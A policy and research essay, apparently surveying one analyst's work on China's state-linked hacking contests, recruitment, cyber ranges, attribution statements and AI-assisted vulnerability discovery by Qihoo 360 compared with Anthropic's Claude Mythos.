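Companies and universities organise many of the contests, usually with a state body as sponsor. Sponsors include the education ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the internet regulator, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the MPS, the MSS and the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The MPS, the MSS, the PLA and the education ministry each support at least one national contest for students. Cary and Benincasa compare this to several national college sports leagues just for hacking. They admire the result but call the duplication wasteful and advise other countries against copying the system outright.

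The internet regulator and the MPS set the policy behind this in a June 2018 notice. They encouraged ministries to promote contests, told hackers to apply to the MPS before competing abroad, and required contests to disclose flaws to "public security and other relevant departments". The first Tianfu Cup took place five months later, so its organisers already had instructions to give the police what competitors found, including the iPhone attack that hackers then used against Uyghurs. Nobody has shown that the organisers did so. The notice also banned large prizes, but the Tianfu Cup offered them anyway.

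### From contestant to recruit

Contests give recruiters a ranked list of people who can do the work, and some organisers use it formally. The Information Security Ironman Triathlon, which a bureau of the MSS founded with the education ministry in 2016, attracted more than 300 universities in 2024. At the first contest, the organisers chose 90 students for a three-month closed training camp, after which a committee recommended students to companies in an industry association. Since 2024, everyone who reaches the semi-finals has been entered in a National Cybersecurity Talent Database. Cary and Benincasa point out that the database is hard to find and search, which would be odd if it were meant to help private employers. They acknowledge that the project may never have got started.

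The MPS uses the Wangding Cup to find candidates for its own talent programme, according to Cary and Benincasa, who rely partly on documents they hold privately. They found no formal recruitment at the Qiang Wang Cup, which the PLA's Information Engineering University co-hosts, but think the PLA is unlikely to ignore the opportunity to recruit there. i-SOON, a contractor, created its own contest, the Anxun Cup, to attract talent, as Uren noted.

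Chinese intelligence may also be interested in foreigners who attend hacking contests. An American student called Matt told Cary and Benincasa about a trip to China for Real World CTF, a contest sponsored by the security company Chaitin. Two women, one of whom Matt had seen working at the event, paid for his group's dinner and asked for his contact details. He gave them an internet phone number, later received an image file on it, and deleted the number without opening the file. Cary and Benincasa describe this as an approach by Chinese intelligence and think others probably still happen. The account comes from one person, and nobody identified who the women worked for.

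These examples show that the security services run contests and collect the names of people who do well. None documents a named contestant joining an intelligence agency. How many of these people the services hire, and for what work, is unknown.

### The contest at Northwestern Polytechnical University

Cary and Benincasa suggest that students at one contest, the first Zhujian Cup, may have hacked a real foreign target. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does defence research and holds a top-secret clearance, hosted the contest on 30 and 31 December 2023. Two hundred students from 29 universities took part.

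Before competing in the Zhujian Cup, participants had to fill in a political background check covering problems among their relatives and friends. They also signed a pledge to keep the contest secret, avoid disrupting the target system, and help delete the data they took and any backdoors (hidden ways back in) they installed. An ordinary CTF takes place on a network that exists only for the contest, so there is nothing to delete. None of the Zhujian Cup's sponsors is known for supplying such networks, and the organisers described one stage as an attack on a target on the public network. Unusually, no participant seems to have written about the contest online. The date would also have suited an attack on a foreign organisation while its staff were away for New Year.

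Two cases may be precedents. Intrusion Truth linked APT40 to contests at Hainan University that were used to find flaws and recruit students. The security company ThreatConnect found overlap between the infrastructure used for a contest at Southeast University and that used in the hack of Anthem, an American health insurer.

Cary and Benincasa acknowledge that they have no conclusive proof. The documents are good evidence that the students attacked a live system, but weaker evidence that it was foreign. The pledge refers to "authorized" targets and forbids students to reveal flaws in "critical information infrastructure", Chinese law's term for important systems inside China. Students testing a Chinese company's network with its permission would need to make much the same promises. 1 January is also a holiday in China, so the date does not show that the target was foreign.

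### Training on cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network used for practising attack and defence and for hacking contests. Cary and Benincasa found that most of the recurring contests rely on Integrity Tech or a competitor, Cyber Peace, and that Integrity Tech supplied the ranges for at least 26 of the 52 contests with a capture-the-flag element. A range operator can record how every team attacks and defends. Cary and Benincasa think this probably helped Integrity Tech's alleged hacking, though they do not know by how much.

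Benincasa later studied the cyber range business with Mei Danowski of Natto Thoughts. In *LABScon25 Replay*, a recording of their 2025 conference talk, they discuss 120 Chinese companies that provide ranges and "attack-defence live-fire" exercises, in an industry with more than 4,000 providers of products and services. They count these exercises, along with hacking contests and bug bounties, among the main ways the government improves its cyber capabilities.

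Their three main cases are i-SOON, Sichuan Silence and Integrity Tech. Between late 2024 and early 2025 the US government indicted or sanctioned people or companies in each case, alleging links to groups that attacked American government and infrastructure systems. All three also sell range services, and Danowski and Benincasa call them a seedbed for China's offensive talent. The companies may train people who then hack for the state, or they may sell training because they already employ skilled hackers. Three cases are also weak evidence about the other 117 of the 120 companies, most of whose customers may just want to defend their own networks. The talk drew on a report that might settle some of this but had apparently not come out by early December 2026.

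A leak in early 2026 gave firmer evidence that some ranges serve offensive purposes. The documents describe a platform called Expedition Cloud, which copies the infrastructure networks of China's neighbours around the South China Sea and in Indochina. According to New Kerala's *China's "Expedition Cloud" Cyber Platform Trains for Attacks on Neighbors*, exercises have separate reconnaissance and attack groups and cover power, energy transmission and transport. Benincasa told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that this was the first time researchers had seen a Chinese range built to mimic critical infrastructure. Cary was sure the platform was made for a state customer, although nobody has seen a purchase order. The documents don't show whether anyone who trained on the platform later attacked the real networks.

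### How much grew from below

Benincasa argues that the talent formed outside the state, in the forums, and that the state gradually absorbed it. The early history supports the first claim, since the red hackers organised themselves when formal training barely existed, and the government was prosecuting some of them by 2009. The contests followed a similar course. Their number rose quickly after 2013, when Blue Lotus, a team from Tsinghua University, became the first Chinese team to reach the finals of the CTF at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. From 2017 to 2023 there were between 37 and 56 contests a year. Most of the growth therefore came before the 2018 notice, though the state was already involved by 2016, when the MSS co-founded the Ironman Triathlon.

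The second half of the thesis needs qualifying, because the state seems to have been involved early. Knownsec's own company history, which Cary and Benincasa cite, dates its support for the MSS to 2008, before the crackdown on hackers and five years before the Snowden leaks. Kozy told the congressional commission in 2022 that one of the ministry's advantages was that its provincial offices had successfully recruited leading figures from underground hacking groups. This suggests that officials were recruiting individual hackers while the police closed forums, so "absorbed later" makes the process sound more orderly than it was.

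Cyber ranges fit the thesis of growth from below least well. An earlier study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that 19 of China's 34 provinces had built or were building them. Five of the ranges had demonstrable ties to the military or security services. CSET interpreted the construction as a concerted government effort with industry and universities. People entering the profession today may train on a state-backed range and compete in a state-sponsored contest, so the thesis mostly describes the founding generation.

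Even for that generation, a list of 40 prominent people is limited evidence of how much the forums mattered. It shows that some of them went from the forums into companies and alleged espionage, and that many knew each other. The RUSI commentary gives six of the 40 as examples of people linked to state operations, so the full number may be higher. But Benincasa selected people who became influential, which makes the red hackers look more important than a random sample of forum users would. Such a list also leaves out hackers who trained only in military academies and those who stayed out of sight. To show that the forums mattered more than other routes, he would have to start with China's known state hackers and count how many came through each route.

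Sven Herpig (2026) examines who controls China's hackers now in *Not Out of Control*, a study for the European think tank interface. He is responding to a senior FBI official who said that China's hacker-for-hire ecosystem had "gotten out of control". He thinks Beijing tolerates the disorder as a consequence of running so many operations. The central government controls the security bureaus, but provinces hand out much of the work, and contractors break into targets on their own initiative and sell what they find, as i-SOON did.

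Herpig's best evidence is what the government punishes. Since 2021 it has suspended or excluded leading companies from military procurement in more than twenty enforcement actions, all over how they had won contracts rather than how they hacked. Beijing has also cracked down on online fraud, which shows that it can police the internet on a large scale when it wants to. Herpig found only one period when the government restrained hackers' conduct, around the 2015 agreement between the United States and China, and the effect did not last. He concludes that the government could correct its hackers but chooses not to.

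The comparison with fraud is the weak point, because police have every reason to stop fraud, while the agencies that would have to discipline contractors also buy from them. Provincial bureaus may be protecting useful suppliers from the central government, and to outsiders this would look much like deliberate tolerance. The objection doesn't undermine Herpig's view of responsibility, since he holds China responsible for building the system and buying what it produces, whether or not it ordered each intrusion.

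Herpig and Benincasa give similar accounts of the ecosystem's origins. Herpig also writes that the commercial market in access and hacking tools grew largely by itself before the state drew it in. They differ more on how tightly the state now controls the system. Benincasa describes a "tightly integrated ecosystem" under increasing institutional control, while Herpig describes operators working loosely within limits that Beijing sets or has so far respected. Much of Benincasa's evidence for control comes from training and recruitment, where ministries sponsor the contests and keep the lists of winners. Herpig's evidence concerns what hackers do on the job, and the i-SOON files, which show the company seeking buyers for stolen data, fit his description of that work better.

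## Policy advice, commentary and statements on AI

In April 2025 Benincasa, a fellow of Virtual Routes, argued in its online magazine Binding Hook that EU states should depend less on high-risk foreign technology and build more proactive cyber capabilities. China's reporting rules are a concrete reason to reduce this dependence, since they mean the authorities may learn of a flaw in Chinese-made network equipment before European customers receive a fix.

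EU governments adopted common measures for securing 5G networks in 2020, but these have had little effect. Huawei and ZTE, the main Chinese suppliers, have declined by only 5-10% in Europe since then, according to Wang (2026), in *European Strategic Formulation on Tech Security vis-à-vis China*, a paper for the Robert Schuman Foundation. Nokia's and Ericsson's market shares in China have fallen by two-thirds over the same period. Digital Watch's *EU cyber rules target global tech dependence* reports that the EU has now proposed making telecoms operators phase out Chinese equipment, because voluntary measures failed.

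Operators would have to replace working equipment, and somebody would have to pay for it. Digital Watch says divisions among member states threaten the reform. Europe also depends on Chinese technology well beyond telecoms. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, points to a December 2025 EU policy document in which Chinese technology features in every high-risk area needing urgent action, from chips to power grids. European officials have also warned about relying on American cloud and satellite services, so "high-risk foreign technology" could come to include suppliers that European governments use every day.

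Replacing Chinese equipment would also do little about flaws in American products, the main concern of *From Vegas to Chengdu*. Removing Huawei antennas, for example, does not protect an operator from a flaw in Microsoft Exchange. Western suppliers that do business in China also fall under the reporting rules, so switching to them may not stop the Chinese authorities from learning of a flaw.

"Proactive" cyber capabilities usually involve getting into attackers' systems to watch or disrupt them before they strike. This often requires undisclosed security flaws. Keeping those flaws secret conflicts with Benincasa's 2021 case for disclosure, because it also leaves them open to Chinese hackers. Attackers often work through other people's hijacked devices, so an operation against them can damage bystanders' equipment. It can also provoke retaliation.

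Europe would need skilled people for this work. In the RUSI commentary on the red hackers, Benincasa writes that ignoring civilian hackers "comes with strategic risk" for countries planning how to develop talent and work with companies. His examples of what such hackers can become include Chen Peiwen, Kevin Shen and Shu Junliang, who led top university CTF teams and then started companies built on offensive skills.

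The commentary doesn't include a specific plan for applying this lesson. The red hackers learned partly by breaking into real targets, which no European government could encourage. Contests are a legal alternative, though Benincasa and Cary advise against copying China's contest system outright. If European governments worked more closely with companies, they would also face the problem Benincasa raises about China, which is whether a flaw found by a private researcher goes first to the product's maker or to an intelligence agency.

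### China starts naming foreign hackers

For years, Western governments named Chinese hackers, but China rarely named foreign ones. In April 2025, Benincasa and Mei Danowski wrote in Natto Thoughts about how this was changing. They compared China's statements about alleged Taiwanese and American hackers with Western statements about Chinese hackers.

The change had begun in September 2024, when the MSS named three members of Taiwan's military cyber command, ICEFCOM, and linked them to a hacktivist group called Anonymous64. In March 2025 it named four more. According to Risky Bulletin's *China says Taiwan's military is behind PoisonIvy APT*, the ministry accused the four of hacking government agencies, military targets, critical sectors and private companies, and described one as the head of a centre and another as a team leader. Risky Business' *China's MSS Doxxes and Threatens Taiwanese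 APT Operators* reports that this time the ministry also published their passport-style photographs, birthdates and ID numbers. The Record's *China accuses Taiwan-linked group of cyberattacks* calls the naming of individuals a new development in Chinese attribution, but the ministry had already done this in September, so the March announcement was new mainly in the amount of personal detail.

In April, China extended the practice to the United States by naming alleged operatives of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service. According to Gizmodo's *Beijing Responds to Tariffs by Outing Alleged NSA Hackers by Name*, this came shortly after a Chinese government report of 3 April of more than 270,000 cyberattacks during that winter's games. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos, quoted on Slashdot, called it an escalation and said Chinese allegations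 were becoming more specific and timely.

The Chinese statements had therefore come closer to American practice in naming people, but the United States also files criminal charges, setting out acts that prosecutors would have to prove if the accused ever came to court. The MSS named the four Taiwanese in a post on the messaging app Weixin, which does not commit the ministry to proving anything. An ID number shows that the ministry knows who someone is, which may frighten that person and their colleagues, but it is not evidence that they broke into a particular network.

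Risky Bulletin scornfully called the March statement propaganda. It also noted that the MSS accused Taiwan of hiring outside hackers and security companies soon after the United States made the same accusation against China. Taiwan may do this, but the similarity between the two accusations is a reason to want evidence.

China now also names those it accuses of hacking, as Western governments do, and readers in other countries may see little difference between the two sides' accusations. Weber (2025), in *China’s attribution strategy has changed; it’s time for us to catch up*, recommends that Western states make more accusations jointly, address a wider global audience and answer disinformation before it spreads. Benincasa's 2023 proposal to back accusations with open-source evidence would help persuade that wider audience, but it may be harder to carry out in joint statements because every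 government involved has to agree on what to release.

### The review of *Full Stack Spies*

Benincasa explains most clearly why he studies whole systems in his September 2026 Lawfare review of *Full Stack Spies*, a book on cyber espionage by Ahana Datta Fasel. Hurst's page for the book describes her as an adviser on national security to UK Research and Innovation, a public research funder. In the review, Benincasa complains that technical specialists tend to look at how an operation works while policymakers look at its strategic consequences, and that people debating policy still struggle to connect the two.

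He presents the book as an attempt to do so. It begins with the hackers and engineers who carry out operations ("tradecraft"), moves to the governments that direct or enable them ("statecraft"), and ends with how cyber competition develops between states ("instability"). Benincasa praises this structure as well suited to a field in which the systems behind the hacking are often opaque and fragmented, and he organises his review the same way. The book is mainly about the United States and China, but he notes that it also gives substantial attention to Russia.

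i-SOON's speculative thefts are a good example of why the wider view helps. An analyst who studied only the malware could describe how the hackers got in but not why, and a policymaker who assumed that an agency had ordered the theft would misread Beijing's intentions.

But the wider view rarely identifies who carried out a given intrusion. It can also make ordinary commercial ties look sinister, because in a small industry most security companies have some connection to a contractor or a ministry.

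### Readers and influence

ETH Zurich's repository page lists only three publications by Benincasa from 2023 to 2025, which means that much of the work has appeared elsewhere, in forms suited to different readers. The CSS reports give specialists the full evidence, such as the thousands of bug bounty entries behind *From Vegas to Chengdu*. The RUSI commentary, written for officials and policy researchers, condenses *Before Vegas* into a short history with a lesson for governments. Lawfare's readers come from law and national security, and the review there is a call for them to pay more attention to how hacking capabilities develop.

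Natto Thoughts is closer to people who track hackers professionally. Danowski, who co-founded it in 2023, has worked at Microsoft, Accenture and Verisign and supported US government organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mei Danowski* profile. In a February 2025 article there, Benincasa described the Pangu Team, researchers known for removing Apple's restrictions on iPhones, as a member of i-SOON's "exploit-sharing network". The article connects elite researchers to a contractor more directly than his 2024 report did. Malpedia, a malware reference library run by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, lists it alongside related work such as the Natto Team's *HAFNIUM-Linked Hacker Xu Zewei* (2025).

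Benincasa can present research early and to a technical audience at conferences, as he and Danowski did with their study of cyber ranges at LABScon in 2025. Journalists mostly ask him to explain what a new disclosure means, as The Record did with the Expedition Cloud leak.

Other analysts also consult him directly. The French security company Sekoia (2025) based a report on China's offensive cyber ecosystem partly on interviews with prominent researchers, and thanked Benincasa, Cary and Ivan Kwiatkowski for their insights. Few people study this subject publicly, and they write together and interview one another. Agreement between Sekoia and Benincasa is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two teams working separately.

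Policy changes caused by the work are harder to find. Microsoft restricted MAPP soon after the article by Benincasa, Cary and Danowski appeared, but the suspected leak alone gave the company reason to act.

### AI and the search for flaws

Benincasa's main public statement on AI is his 22 April 2026 analysis for Natto Thoughts of what the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 says its AI can do. He has said little about AI outside this analysis and the press coverage of it, neither of which discusses using AI to train hackers.

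Anthropic, an American AI company, had just unveiled Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. It gave access only to selected organisations so that they could fix their systems before attackers found the same flaws. In the same weeks, Qihoo 360 announced that a system of cooperating AI agents had found close to 1,000 vulnerabilities, including more than 50 high-severity ones in products such as Windows, Microsoft Office, Android and OpenClaw, a framework for building AI agents. According to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*, the company said its AI found a critical Office flaw in minutes after it had gone unnoticed for about eight years.

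The company also said that it won the revived Tianfu Cup in January and that AI helped it find about half of the flaws it identified there. This is a rare indication of what happened at the contest and suggests that at least one leading company took part despite the small prizes.

One of the flaws Qihoo 360 claims to have found is in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, but Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with finding it. The claim may still be true, because two teams can find the same flaw separately, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution about the rest of the list.

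Benincasa told reporters that Qihoo 360 appeared to be presenting itself as a direct competitor to Mythos. In his analysis, the company's AI did not yet match the reasoning described for Mythos and was closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the search for flaws. Even if Qihoo 360 had exaggerated, he saw AI becoming "a scalable engine for vulnerability research", as Insurance Journal reports.

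He thinks China's institutions may matter more than the gap between the models. He argues that because Chinese companies must report flaws to the government, better discovery can "translate more directly into offensive use" than in the United States or Europe. Qihoo 360, a top-tier supplier of flaws to the MSS, strongly supports this argument. The US government was also moving to give federal agencies a version of Mythos, which narrows the contrast, but American law does not require Anthropic to hand over every flaw the model finds.

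The argument also shares a weakness with the 2024 report, because nobody has publicly traced a flaw found by Qihoo 360's AI to a Chinese hacking operation. The Office flaw is listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so the Chinese state could at most have known about it before the public did.

AI may also make such head starts rarer. Mozilla said that Mythos had helped it find more than 270 flaws in its Firefox browser, and a software maker that finds the flaws in its products first leaves fewer for others to exploit. AI could make China less dependent on the few elite researchers at the centre of Benincasa's 2024 report, since a company with a good enough AI system would lose less when someone like Yuki Chen left.

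Later in 2026, Qihoo 360 unveiled two AI models, one for finding flaws and one for automated defence. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, called the first the "Chinese Mythos" and said it had found 3,432 flaws, of which the government had confirmed 105, according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*. Zhou acknowledged that it was 20-30% behind American models, which fits Benincasa's assessment in April.
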